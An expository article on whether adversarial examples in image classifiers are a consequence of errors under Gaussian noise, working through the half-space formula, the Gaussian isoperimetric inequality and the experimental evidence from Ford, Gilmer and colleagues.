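# Are adversarial examples merely test error in noise?

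## What does it mean to call adversarial examples test error in noise?

An adversarial example is an input close to one that a classifier labels correctly, chosen so that the classifier gets it wrong. In the familiar cases, someone changes the pixel values of a photograph by amounts too small to see, and a neural network that had correctly named the animal in it now names a different one. Random noise, like the grain in a photograph taken in poor light, also causes image classifiers to make mistakes, and their accuracy falls below that of people looking at the same picture.

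Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argued that a classifier's errors on noisy images and its vulnerability to adversarial examples are linked. If a classifier gets even a small share of noisy images wrong, they reasoned, we should expect it to also get some images very close to the clean one wrong, and adversarial examples are those errors. The conference listing puts Gilmer first, so the paper is also cited as Gilmer, Ford and colleagues (2019).

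### Pictures, errors and noise

An image classifier takes a list of numbers and outputs a label. The numbers are brightness values, three for each pixel of a colour picture, and they usually run from 0 to 1. A list of n numbers is also a point in n-dimensional space, so any two pictures have a distance between them. Training fits the classifier to labelled pictures, and its test error is the fraction of new pictures of the same kind that it labels incorrectly. The error set is all the inputs that the classifier labels incorrectly, including pictures that no camera will ever take. The decision boundary is the surface where the label changes.

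The running example here is a panda from the ImageNet photograph collection, one of the pictures Ford and colleagues examined. Gaussian noise is added by changing each pixel value by a separate random number, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ. With σ at 0.08, their network labelled one in a thousand noisy copies a miniature poodle. The noise error rate, written μ, is the probability that the network mislabels a picture after such noise is added. It is defined for one picture, one network and one σ, and it rests on the assumption that a noisy panda still counts as a panda.

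The ℓ2 norm measures the size of a change to a picture by its Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. Small changes to very many pixels add up in the ℓ2 norm, so noise at σ = 0.08 puts a typical noisy panda at an ℓ2 distance of about 31 from the original. But Ford and colleagues found a picture at distance 0.189, more than 160 times closer, that the network called a poodle. Spread evenly over the photograph, that change would alter each value by about an eighth of the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

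They found it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The method computes how the network's output changes with each pixel value, moves the picture a small step in the direction that most favours a wrong label, brings it back within a permitted distance if necessary, and repeats. A successful search gives an upper bound on the adversarial distance, which is the distance from the picture to the nearest point of the error set, but there may be a nearer error that the search missed. For the panda, the search that ended at 0.189 was aiming for "poodle", while a search that accepted any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024.

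The permitted distance is part of the threat model, which states what changes an adversary may make. A common threat model for photographs lets every pixel value change by up to 8 steps out of 255, which is a limit in the ℓ∞ norm. In adversarial training, a search such as PGD looks for the most harmful change to each training picture within the limit, and the network learns to give the changed picture its original label. Gaussian augmentation takes less compute because it adds random noise to the training pictures instead of searching for harmful changes.

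We can measure the same error set by the distance from an input to the set's nearest point, or by how much of the noise around that input falls inside the set. Researchers still make this distinction. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) contrasts the worst perturbation within a given radius with the probability that a random one leaves the prediction unchanged.

### The puzzle as it first looked

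Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They used an optimisation routine to look for the smallest change to an image that would make a network output a wrong label of their choosing. For every sample they tried, on every network, they found a change that was hard to see. Their illustrations for AlexNet, the leading ImageNet network of the time, show various photographs that the network labelled correctly before the change and "ostrich" after it.

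The result was strange because random noise did much less harm when *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* compared the two on small networks that read handwritten digits. For two of these networks, chosen changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel made every training digit come out wrong. Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1, a larger disturbance, caused no errors on the same digits, and noise at σ = 0.3 caused errors on 4 to 5%. Under noise at σ = 1, which left digits barely legible to a person, about half still came out right. The natural conclusion, recorded in the reading notes *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, is that "it's not just the magnitude of the noise, it's something about the structure".

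The structure also carried over from one network to another. Szegedy and colleagues split the training digits into two halves and trained a network on each. Changes chosen to fool the first network, enlarged to 0.1 per pixel, made the second misclassify 43% of test digits. Random noise of the same size raised the second network's error rate only to 2.7%, from 2.1% on clean digits.

They guessed that adversarial examples might sit in pockets of extremely low probability, so rare that a test set never hits one, yet so densely scattered that one lies near almost every picture, much as the rational numbers lie among the reals. They added that they did not know how often such errors occur. On this view, an account of adversarial examples has to explain why a neural network's error set is so peculiar.

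Their own results already gave some reason for doubt. Three of the digit classifiers they tested were linear, and a linear classifier has flat boundaries between its classes, so it can't have scattered pockets. The most accurate of the three failed completely at an average change of 0.062 per pixel, about the same as the deeper networks. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) soon pointed out that linear classifiers in general have this problem, which many people had taken to be a flaw of deep networks.

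### From flat boundaries to noisy pictures

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that where the decision boundary is nearly flat, a change in a random direction must be about √d times as long as the best-chosen change to cross it, where d is the number of pixel values. For a digit of 784 pixels, the factor is 28. A network fooled by a chosen change of 0.06 per pixel should then tolerate random changes of up to roughly 1.7 per pixel, which is at least the right order of magnitude for the digits that survived noise at σ = 1. To this extent, high-dimensional geometry with an ordinary boundary would produce the contrast between tolerance of noise and weakness against chosen changes that looked so odd in 2013.

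In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial task, telling apart points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. They tested one trained network on 20 million random points and saw no errors. A deliberate search still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. They then proved that any model that misclassifies a small fixed share of the inner sphere must have errors close to most of it, however the errors are arranged. They write that, for the spheres, explaining why models are vulnerable reduces to explaining why they make any errors at all.

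With real images such as handwritten digits, a small test error on clean images does not force errors to be as near as they are. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error set covering 1% of digits that lay at an average distance of 6.59 from them, whereas an ordinary trained network with a test error of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. They suggested a possible way around this problem using the mistakes that good vision models make in large, visible noise, and Ford and colleagues took up that approach. Nobody can write down the distribution of natural photographs, but the noisy copies of a single photograph follow a Gaussian distribution exactly, so a theorem about Gaussian distributions applies to them whatever the photograph shows.

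### Which test error?

In the paper's title, "test error" means the error rate on pictures with noise added, not the error rate on clean pictures by which people usually judge a classifier. The two can differ greatly for a single network. In the 2019 experiments, an ImageNet network trained only on clean photographs labelled 75.9% of clean test photographs correctly, but only 40.3% of photographs with Gaussian noise, averaged over five levels of severity.

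Training on noise narrows the gap but doesn't close it. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, a normally trained network reached 95% accuracy on clean test pictures. Ford and colleagues trained the same kind of network with noise at σ = 0.15. It reached 99.9% accuracy on its noisy training pictures, but 77.5% on new pictures with the same noise.

The argument concerns errors on noisy images, so it can apply even to a classifier with excellent scores on clean ones. This distinction also resolves an apparent contradiction with other researchers' reports that adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. Ford and colleagues answer that their claim ties robustness to accuracy in noise, which adversarial training improved in most of their experiments.

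An average over a test set could still mislead, because a few very hard pictures might account for all the errors in noise while the rest have no errors nearby. Ford and colleagues checked this for a network trained and tested at σ = 0.1. About 40% of the test pictures had an error rate in noise of at least one in a thousand, the rate for the panda.

### Three strengths of one claim

The view that adversarial examples are a consequence of error in noise (the noise account) can mean several things, and much of the disagreement about it arises because people don't say which meaning they intend.

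The most modest claim, consistency, is that adversarial examples are about as close as the error rate in noise would suggest. The expected distance comes from the half-space model, which treats the error set near a picture as everything on one side of a flat boundary and uses a formula to convert μ and σ into a distance. For the panda picture, the formula gives 0.246, and PGD found an image misclassified as a poodle at 0.189. The image misclassified as an indri, at 0.024, is about a tenth of the predicted distance away, but the prediction reflects only the poodle errors. The consistency claim is about measured networks, so further measurements could overturn it.

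The implication claim is the mathematical claim that a nonzero error rate in noise forces nearby errors to exist. No measurement could overturn it, though one can ask how near the errors are and what they are near to. Ford and colleagues write that the error rate "logically implies" small adversarial perturbations, but they are referring to perturbations of noisy images. The theorem limits the distance from a typical noisy panda to the nearest error. For the clean panda at the centre of the cloud, they rely on the half-space model and on experiment.

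The paper says there is "no need to invoke any strange properties of the decision boundary" to account for errors at the distances observed. This argues against ideas like the scattered pockets. It does not amount to the full-explanation claim, that the noise error rate explains everything about adversarial vulnerability. The paper takes the errors in noise as given. Why a network makes those errors is a separate question, as is why changes chosen against one network so often fool another. A noise error rate is a single number for each picture and each σ, with no information about the direction in which the errors lie. It therefore cannot by itself explain why two networks trained on different digits have errors in the same direction. A rival account, on which classifiers rely on predictive but fragile patterns in the data, starts from this point.

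Still, the stronger reading is understandable, because the title calls adversarial examples a "consequence" of error in noise. The abstract instead calls the two "manifestations of the same underlying phenomenon". If both are manifestations of something else, then error in noise does not cause adversarial examples, and the cause has yet to be named. In slides for a later talk, Gilmer cited the paper under the heading "Why do our models have adversarial examples?", which suggests a fuller answer than the paper gives. The paper concludes that, given how networks perform in noise, nobody should be surprised to find adversarial examples as close as they are. Theorists have kept working on why adversarial examples exist, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

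## How does a small error rate in noise put an error close by?

The half-space model treats every point beyond a flat boundary as an error, and a formula for the adversarial distance follows in a few steps. For error sets of other shapes, a theorem about Gaussian distributions bounds this distance.

### The distance to a flat boundary

Write n for the number of pixel values in a picture and d for the distance from the clean picture to the boundary. The shortest route to a flat boundary runs at right angles to it. We can describe that direction by a list of n numbers, w₁ to wₙ, whose squares add up to 1. Noise adds a random number zᵢ to each pixel value, and so moves the picture towards the boundary by

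w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ.

The rest of the noise moves the picture parallel to the boundary, which brings it no closer. A noisy picture is therefore an error exactly when this sum is greater than d.

The zᵢ are independent Gaussian numbers, each with variance σ², the square of its standard deviation. Multiplying zᵢ by wᵢ multiplies its variance by wᵢ². A sum of independent Gaussian numbers is also Gaussian, and its variance is the sum of their variances. Here that is σ²(w₁² + … + wₙ²), which equals σ² because the wᵢ² sum to 1. So the movement towards the boundary is a Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, whichever way the boundary faces.

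Let Φ(t) be the probability that a Gaussian number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t, and let Φ⁻¹ be the reverse operation, which takes a probability and returns t. The bell curve is symmetrical, so the chance of moving more than d towards the boundary equals the chance of moving more than d away from it, which is Φ(−d/σ). This gives

μ = Φ(−d/σ), and therefore d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

The minus sign is there because Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative when μ is below one half.

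Ford and colleagues illustrate the formula with a linear model that gets 1% of noisy pictures wrong at σ = 0.1. A standard Gaussian number falls below −2.33 one time in a hundred, so the nearest error is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23, from the clean picture. The panda's error rate is one in a thousand, so the multiplier is 3.09, which gives the predicted distance of about 0.25.

This is exact only for two classes. A linear classifier with ten classes has up to nine flat boundaries around a picture, one for each wrong label, and the 1% of errors may be split among them. If one boundary accounts for all the errors, the distance is 0.23 as before. If all nine are equally far away, each accounts for at least a ninth of a percent, and the distance is at most 0.31. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the limit rises only to 0.43, because the multiplier grows very slowly as the error rate falls.

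### Where the number of pixels comes in

The number of pixel values doesn't appear in the formula. Adding pixels adds directions in which noise can move the picture, but for a given boundary all the new directions can be taken as parallel to the boundary, so movement along them doesn't affect whether the picture crosses it.

Extra pixel values make the noise longer. Its squared length is a sum of n squares that average σ² each, so its length is close to σ√n. (One sentence in Ford and colleagues gives the length as σ, which is a slip; their figure has σ√n.) With σ = 0.1 and only three pixel values, a typical noisy picture is about 0.17 from the clean one, and the nearest error is farther away, at 0.23. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so the typical noisy picture is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far as the nearest error, which is still at 0.23.

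The length of the noise also varies very little. *Concentration of measure in probability and high-dimensional statistical learning* (Aubrun, 2020) bounds how often a Gaussian vector is much longer or shorter than usual. For CIFAR-10 pictures at σ = 0.1, these bounds put about 99% of noisy copies at a distance between 5.24 and 5.84 from the original. Practically none of the noisy pictures will be near the clean one, so a test with random noise would practically never find the error at distance 0.23.

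An adversary can cross the boundary with a much smaller step than random noise usually needs, because the adversary chooses the sign of each change. Suppose that every pixel value counts equally in the direction w, so that each wᵢ is about 0.018 in size. To move 0.23 straight towards the boundary, an adversary changes each value by about 0.004, roughly one step of 255, with signs chosen so that all 3,072 changes move the picture towards the boundary. Random noise at σ = 0.1 typically changes each value by about 25 steps, but the signs are random, so the effects along w mostly cancel. The noise typically moves the picture only about 0.1 along w, and only one noisy picture in a hundred gets as far as 0.23 towards the boundary.

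We can see the same thing on a sphere. Noisy copies nearly all lie at the same distance from the clean picture, so we can think of them as spread over the surface of a sphere centred on it. A flat boundary slices off a cap, and the cap's share of the surface is approximately the error rate. On an ordinary globe, a cap with 1% of the surface is a small disc around the pole, and the cut lies 98% of the way from the centre to the pole. In 3,072 dimensions, the cut lies only about 4% of the way out. Most of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere is close to the equator, whichever direction one chooses as the pole, so a cap has to reach almost to the equator before it holds even 1%. Gilmer and colleagues drew the same caps for their task with two concentric spheres.

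Fawzi and colleagues found this same √n gap between random and chosen changes, and *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had already proved it for linear classifiers. The exact ratio depends on the error rate. For Gaussian noise and an error rate of 1%, the length of the noise is √n/2.33 times the distance to the boundary, or about 24 times for CIFAR-10.

The boundary doesn't have to be flat for this to work. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes only that the boundary fits between two parallel planes, one slightly nearer to the picture than the closest boundary point and one slightly farther. If the planes are 10% nearer and 10% farther, the error rate must lie between the rates for the two planes, so the distance that the formula predicts is within 10% of the true one. However, the boundary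 has to stay between the planes wherever the noise is likely to land. For a CIFAR-10 picture, that means out to a distance of more than 5, when the nearest error is at 0.23. Measurements are needed to tell whether trained networks have boundaries like this.

Franceschi and colleagues also allowed noise that is stronger in some directions than in others. The derivation still holds if σ is the standard deviation of the noise along w. Two kinds of noise with the same average length can therefore produce very different error rates on the same classifier.

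### When the boundary can have any shape

A neural network's error set could have any shape, and the half-space derivation alone gives no reason to expect errors nearby if the boundary is badly curved. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies to sets of every shape. It identifies the shape with the least boundary for its size, where size is the probability that a noisy picture lands in the set. An older result similarly shows that a circle has the shortest perimeter for a given area.

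The theorem is about enlargements. The ε-enlargement of a set consists of the set and every point within distance ε of it. If the set is a classifier's error set, a noisy picture lies in the enlargement when it is already an error or when some change of length ε or less would make it one. Suppose that noise lands in a set with probability μ, and let a = Φ⁻¹(μ). The theorem states that noise lands in the ε-enlargement with probability at least

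Φ(a + ε/σ).

For a half-space, the probability is exactly this. According to Latała's *On Some Inequalities for Gaussian Measures*, Borell and, independently, Sudakov and Tsirel'son proved the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality in the early 1970s.

A picture from *Discrepancy Theory* (2026) makes the formula easier to read. It matches any set with a half-line from minus infinity to a point a, chosen so that a standard one-dimensional Gaussian variable falls on the half-line with the same probability that noise falls in the set. When the set grows by ε, the endpoint of the matching half-line moves by at least ε/σ. If the set is a half-space, the endpoint moves by exactly ε/σ.

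To see why half-spaces grow least, compare three sets that each catch 1% of the noise, and enlarge each of them by σ.

- A half-space that begins 2.33σ from the clean picture grows to catch 9.2%.
- Two half-spaces on opposite sides of the clean picture, each catching half a percent and beginning 2.58σ away, grow to catch 11.5% between them.
- A thin slab that runs straight through the clean picture grows to catch 69%.

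The slab has the most noisy pictures near it because noise is densest there. The pair of half-spaces lies far out, where noise is sparse, but it has two faces, with noisy pictures near both. A single half-space has only one face, and all of its probability lies as far out in one direction as possible. Folding that face or breaking the set into fragments would give it more surface, and therefore more neighbours, for the same probability.

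For a given error rate, the scattered pockets of error that Szegedy and colleagues imagined in 2013 would therefore lie closer to a typical noisy picture than errors beyond a flat boundary. A flat boundary keeps errors as far from such a picture as that error rate allows, and *The Anisotropic Gaussian Isoperimetric Inequality and Ehrhard Symmetrization* (2023) records that no other shape does equally well.

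Comparing three sets leaves out every other shape, so it doesn't prove the theorem. Aubrun's proof starts with points spread evenly over a sphere of radius √N in N dimensions, where N is much larger than n, and keeps only the first n coordinates of each point. As N grows, the distribution of these coordinates approaches the standard Gaussian. An older theorem shows that caps are the sets on a sphere that grow least when enlarged. A cap is the part of the sphere that lies in a half-space, so in the limit the property carries over from caps to half-spaces. *Isoperimetric and stable sets for log-concave perturbations of Gaussian measures* (2014) lists several quite different proofs found since, so any doubt about the noise account has to concern how people apply the theorem to classifiers.

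### From the theorem to a typical noisy picture

If the noise error rate μ is below one half, enlarging the error set by ε = −σΦ⁻¹(μ) makes a + ε/σ zero. Since Φ(0) is one half, at least half of all noisy pictures lie within ε of an error. The median distance from a noisy picture to the error set is therefore at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), which is the bound that Ford and colleagues use. If μ is one half or more, the median distance is zero, because at least half of the noisy pictures are already errors.

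With an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy pictures have an error within 0.23. Doubling ε to 0.47 raises that share to at least Φ(2.33), or 99%. For the panda at σ = 0.08, at least half of the noisy copies have an error within about 0.25, and at least 99.9% have one within 0.5. These bounds don't depend on how the network works or was trained.

The expression −σΦ⁻¹(μ) has now appeared in two results that are easy to confuse. In the half-space derivation, which requires a flat boundary, it is the distance from the clean picture to the nearest error. The theorem holds for a boundary of any shape, and there the expression is an upper bound on the median distance from noisy pictures to the nearest error.

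The two agree for a half-space because noise moves half of the copies towards the boundary and half away from it, so the median copy is exactly as far from the boundary as the clean picture. Other error sets don't have this symmetry. For instance, an error set that surrounded the clean picture at a distance could be close to nearly all the noisy copies but far from the clean picture.

The theorem guarantees that an adversary who starts from a typical grainy panda, already at a distance of about 31 from the clean photograph, can produce an error with a further change of no more than 0.25. Such a change would be invisible against the grain. The guarantee doesn't extend to an adversary who starts from the clean photograph.

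### How few errors would be few enough?

We can also use the formula in reverse. If the nearest error is to be at least a distance d away, the error rate in noise must be at most Φ(−d/σ). The table gives this limit for three distances, at moderate and heavy noise.

| Distance to the nearest error | Highest error rate at σ = 0.1 | Highest error rate at σ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 20% |
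| 1 | 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ | 4.8% |
| 5 | about 10⁻⁵⁴⁵ | 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

These rates assume a flat boundary for a clean picture, but for the median noisy picture they are necessary whatever the shape of the error set.

Both columns describe the same boundaries. A flat boundary at distance 0.5 produces about three errors in ten million noisy pictures at σ = 0.1 and one in five at σ = 0.6, because heavier noise crosses it more often. If a classifier meets the requirement at one noise level but not the other, its boundary must be closer than 0.5 or not flat.

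The rates fall so steeply because the tail of the bell curve shrinks roughly as exp(−d²/2σ²), with the distance squared in the exponent. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018), which also builds its results on the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, gives upper and lower bounds on this tail tight enough to compute the smallest entries in the table. Reducing the error rate therefore adds very little distance. At σ = 0.1, cutting it from 1% to 0.1% moves a flat boundary from a distance of 0.23 to 0.31, and another tenfold cut moves it only to 0.37.

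Ford and colleagues state that at σ = 0.6 the error rate must be below 10⁻¹⁵ for the distance to exceed 5. The rate in the table is consistent with this but about 25 times lower, because a rate of exactly 10⁻¹⁵ would put the boundary at 4.8. Nobody could confirm rates this low by sampling. At a million noisy pictures a second, a tester would wait about 800 years on average to see one error at the rate in the table.

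A distance of 5 is a reasonable minimum to ask for between an ImageNet photograph and the nearest error. Ford and colleagues altered one photograph by various distances, each time searching for the change that most reduced its similarity to the original on a standard measure of visual similarity. They report that below a distance of 5, the result looked almost the same as the original. A classifier that matched human judgement on such pictures would make no errors that close.

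Networks of the time had error rates in noise far above those required. In the 2019 experiments, an ImageNet network trained with noise at σ = 0.6 mislabelled about 40% of test photographs with that noise added, and about 27% of clean ones. Even if the network mislabelled every noisy copy of the photographs it got wrong when clean, its average noise error rate on the remaining photographs must have been about 19%. Some of these will have had far lower rates, but a flat boundary at a distance of only 1 requires a rate below 5%.

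Ford and colleagues conclude that substantial ℓ2 robustness on ImageNet will probably require a network that makes almost no errors in heavy noise, unless its decision boundaries are far from flat. That exception helps only with clean images, because a flat boundary is already the best case for noisy ones, so the error rates required for them stay the same.

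## Do trained networks behave as the calculation predicts?

The half-space formula converts a noise error rate into a distance, and we can measure both on a trained network. Ford and colleagues did this for five networks. On CIFAR-10, they tested one network with ordinary training, one with Gaussian augmentation and one with adversarial training. On ImageNet, they tested only the first two kinds, because nobody had released a robust adversarially trained network.

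### From the clean picture to the nearest error

For each test picture, Ford and colleagues found the σ at which the network gets 1% of noisy copies wrong. They then ran PGD from the clean picture and recorded the distance to the nearest error it found. If the boundary is flat, that distance is 2.33σ, so plotting it against σ should give a straight line through zero.

Most points lay close to this line, though the paper shows the fit only in plots and doesn't report the average gap. The slope of 2.33 comes from the bell curve and wasn't fitted to the networks, so the agreement is stronger evidence than a fitted trend would be. It is also evidence against the scattered pockets of error that Szegedy and colleagues imagined, which would have put errors much closer to the clean picture. But PGD follows the slope of the network's output, so it could miss a pocket too small to affect that slope.

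The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network departed most from the line, with errors farther away than predicted. Flat boundaries could account for some of this, since splitting errors evenly among nine wrong labels can put the nearest error about 1.3 times as far away as the formula predicts. PGD may also have missed nearer errors, or the boundary may curve around the picture so that noise crosses it in many directions. The measurements don't distinguish between these explanations. An adversarially trained network for handwritten digits broke the pattern more clearly, because it resisted small changes better than an ordinary network but did worse in noise. Ford and colleagues say this network violates the assumption of a flat boundary.

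PGD can only overestimate the distance to the nearest error. A point on the predicted line is therefore enough to show that errors are at least as close as the noise error rate suggests. It is weaker evidence that boundaries are nearly flat, because the true nearest error might be half as far away. For small networks, researchers can compute the exact distance and see how much a search overestimates it, as *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) does for MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Ford and colleagues could not make this check because exact computation was not feasible for their networks.

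The plots also hide some detail. Each point shows the median of each quantity for a group of 50 pictures, with bars for the middle half of the group. If five of the 50 had errors ten times closer than predicted, neither the median nor the bars would show it. The search stopped at a distance of 1, but the formula predicts a greater distance whenever σ is above 0.43, so the plots can't test it on the pictures that tolerate noise best. The cut-off may also hide part of the adversarially trained network's departure from the line.

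### From a noisy picture to the nearest error

The isoperimetric bound concerns noisy pictures, so Ford and colleagues also measured distances from those. They made 1,000 noisy copies of each test picture, ran 200 steps of PGD from each copy, and took the median distance to the errors found. They plotted this median against the error rate at σ = 0.1, and separately against the σ that gives 1% error. Each point is one picture, so exceptions are visible.

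Ford and colleagues describe the relationship as already close to optimal for all five networks, meaning that the median distances to the nearest error were not far below the half-space value, the largest the theorem allows. This suggests that when we enlarge these networks' error sets, the sets grow to include noisy pictures at about the rate a half-space would.

PGD can miss errors, so it overestimates the median distance. This moves the points up towards the line and makes the error sets look more like half-spaces than they are. If the search misses enough errors, the estimate can even exceed the bound, which the true median distance can't. A better search could only move the points down. This wouldn't contradict the theorem, but it would weaken the evidence that these networks are close to the best case.

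### What the slices show

Ford and colleagues also drew pictures of the error set. Each picture shows a flat slice of image space through three points: a clean image, an error found with random noise, and an error found with PGD. Each point in the slice is coloured by the label the network gave it. In the panda's slice, the region labelled poodle has a nearly straight edge, and both errors lie in the same connected region.

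The table compares the formula with the nearest error found in the cases for which they give numbers.

| Picture and wrong label | σ | Noise error rate | Distance from the formula | Nearest error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda, "poodle" | 0.08 | 0.1% | 0.25 | 0.189 |
| Panda, any wrong label | 0.08 | not reported | – | 0.024 |
| CIFAR-10 picture, "frog" | 0.04 | 0.21% | 0.115 | 0.159 |
| CIFAR-10 picture, any wrong label | 0.05 | 1.7% | 0.106 | 0.12 |

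The poodle at 0.189 is about a quarter closer than predicted, which looks like a fair match in distance, though the error rates match much less well. With a flat boundary at 0.189, the network would classify nine in a thousand noisy pandas as poodles, but it did so with one in a thousand. Distance changes slowly with the error rate, so rough agreement in distance is fairly easy to get.

The indri at 0.024 is harder to judge, because the prediction counts only noisy pandas mislabelled as poodles, and Ford and colleagues don't say how many received some other wrong label. A flat boundary at 0.024 would make the network mislabel 38% of noisy pandas. If the network does mislabel about that many, the half-space model fits this picture and the prediction was off because it used the rate for the wrong class. If the total is instead 1%, the formula gives a distance of 0.186. The nearest error is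 about eight times closer than that, so the indri region must be narrow or sharply curved. The example can't confirm or refute the model until someone counts all the mislabelled noisy pandas.

Searching for one particular label can be misleading. The targeted search overestimated the distance to the nearest error of any kind by a factor of eight. The slice through the errors labelled "poodle" looked like a half-space, even though a much closer error lay in another direction.

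The CIFAR-10 slice has a different problem, because its published numbers are inconsistent. Ford and colleagues state that the network labelled 0.21% of noisy copies "frog" at σ = 0.04, and that the half-space model predicts an error at a distance of 0.081. The formula gives about 0.115 for that rate, as in the table. A prediction of 0.081 would fit a rate of about 2.1%, so someone may have misplaced a decimal point. The appendix contains more slices, apparently of the same picture, with an error rate of 1.7% at σ = 0.05. If the picture and network are the same, a rate of 2.1% in lighter noise is unlikely, and 0.115 is the better prediction.

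PGD found the frog at 0.159, farther than either prediction. If the boundary were flat at that distance, the network would classify only three or four of 100,000 noisy copies as frogs, far fewer than either rate implies. So either PGD missed a nearer frog, or the frog region bends towards the clean picture outside the slice. The slice, where the edge looks straight, shows only two of the 3,072 dimensions.

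The appendix case that counts all wrong labels is the cleanest of the four comparisons. Its error at 0.12 is only about 13% farther away than the formula predicts. Ford and colleagues also averaged many noisy copies that the network misclassified. Each copy was about 2.8 from the clean picture, but their average was only 0.33 away, and the network still misclassified it. Averaging cancels the parts of the noise that point in unrelated directions and keeps the part that the errors share, which is the movement towards the boundary. If the errors were in unrelated pockets, their average should have been close to the clean picture and labelled correctly. This is good evidence that many of the errors in noise lie on the same side of the picture, and it doesn't depend on how well PGD searches.

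Another slice passes through the clean picture and two random errors, and in it the boundary doesn't seem to come near the clean picture. A flat boundary would look the same, because neither noise direction points much towards it. A boundary 0.106 from the picture would cross such a slice at a distance of about 1.7, so we see the nearby error only in a slice chosen to contain it.

### How much curvature is too much?

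No neural network has a perfectly flat boundary, so we need to know how curved a boundary can be before the formula becomes inaccurate. Fawzi and colleagues had already worked this out in 2016 for a related problem, in which an adversary can change a picture only along combinations of m randomly chosen directions. The adversary is confined to one random line when m is 1 and can make any change when m equals n, the number of pixel values. For a flat boundary, the shortest successful change is about √(n/m) times the unrestricted adversarial distance, so an adversary with a hundredth of the directions available needs a change about ten times as long.

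They measured curvature by fitting balls against the boundary between two classes. At each point of the boundary, they took the largest ball that touches it there and stays on one side, did the same on the other side, and kept the smaller ball. The curvature is 1 divided by the smallest radius among the balls they kept. A flat boundary has room for balls of any size, so its curvature is zero, and a sphere of radius R has curvature 1/R.

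Write d for the adversarial distance and κ for the curvature. The main condition in their theorem is that

κd ≤ 0.2 × m/n,

with a correction factor that makes it stricter when m is small. If the boundaries with the nearby classes satisfy the condition, then with high probability the restricted adversary needs a change between 0.875 and 1.45 times √(n/m) × d. These limits also have correction factors, which are close to 1 once m is above about 250.

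The condition limits how far the boundary can bend away from flat over the length of the restricted change. That change has length of about √(n/m) × d, nearly all of it parallel to the boundary. Over a parallel distance L, a surface that curves with radius R bends away from flat by about L²/2R. The condition requires R to be at least 5d × n/m, so the bend is at most d/10, a tenth of the adversarial distance.

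For a single random direction and a CIFAR-10 picture, the theorem's condition requires the smallest ball to have a radius more than 15,000 times the adversarial distance. If the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23, the radius must be over 3,500, while a typical noisy picture at σ = 0.1 is only 5.54 away. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so boundaries that break it may still behave as if they were flat.

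Fawzi and colleagues tested the √(n/m) rule on four networks, one for MNIST, one for CIFAR-10 and two for ImageNet, using 1,000 pictures for each. They varied m from n/4 to n/100 and divided the measured ratio of distances by √(n/m). The result should be 1, and the averages ranged from 1.00 to 1.10. Individual pictures varied more. At m = n/100, the standard deviation was at most 0.08 for the ImageNet networks but 0.34 for the MNIST network, because MNIST pictures have only 784 dimensions, which leaves about eight directions.

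These matches are close, but they cover a shorter range of distances than the noise account requires. At m = n/100, the adversary reaches the boundary at about ten times the distance of the nearest error. Noise that causes 1% error on CIFAR-10 lands about 24 times as far away as the nearest error, and the noisy pandas were more than 160 times as far from the original as the poodle error. Fawzi and colleagues' systematic test stopped at m = n/100. They illustrated a single random direction on only one photograph, a cauliflower that was then classified as an artichoke.

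Because curvature is hard to estimate in so many dimensions, the researchers drew slices of the boundaries instead of computing it. Each slice contained the shortest adversarial change and a random direction, for one picture from each of three networks. The boundaries bent very little except at corners where the regions of two classes met. The theorem allows such corners because its condition applies to each pair of classes separately. The researchers acknowledge that the curvature visible in a slice is not the quantity in the theorem. Ripples that average out over many directions could also produce ratios near 1, so the experiment makes low curvature plausible but does not establish it.

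### Later measurements

The closest later test of flatness is *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023). Han and colleagues worked in the opposite direction from Ford and colleagues, predicting the noise error rate from the network's behaviour at the clean picture. For each wrong label, they took the gap between the network's score for its chosen label and its score for the wrong one, and divided it by how steeply that gap changes. This gives the distance to the boundary if the boundary is flat. They then combined the distances for all the wrong labels into one probability, counting a noisy picture only once if it crosses two boundaries. Using all the wrong labels avoids the difficulty with the panda, where the prediction used only one.

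They compared their predictions with counts from 10,000 noisy copies of each picture. For a CIFAR-10 network, the two agreed well at small σ and less well as σ grew. The agreement improved somewhat when they averaged the scores and slopes over noisy copies rather than using only the clean picture, which suggests that the boundary bends a little between the clean picture and the noisy copies. The agreement also held to larger σ in networks trained with a penalty on steep slopes, a method they describe as equivalent to Gaussian augmentation with unlimited noisy copies. Their results support the idea that boundaries are nearly flat at low noise, but they didn't search for adversarial examples, so they didn't test the predicted adversarial distance.

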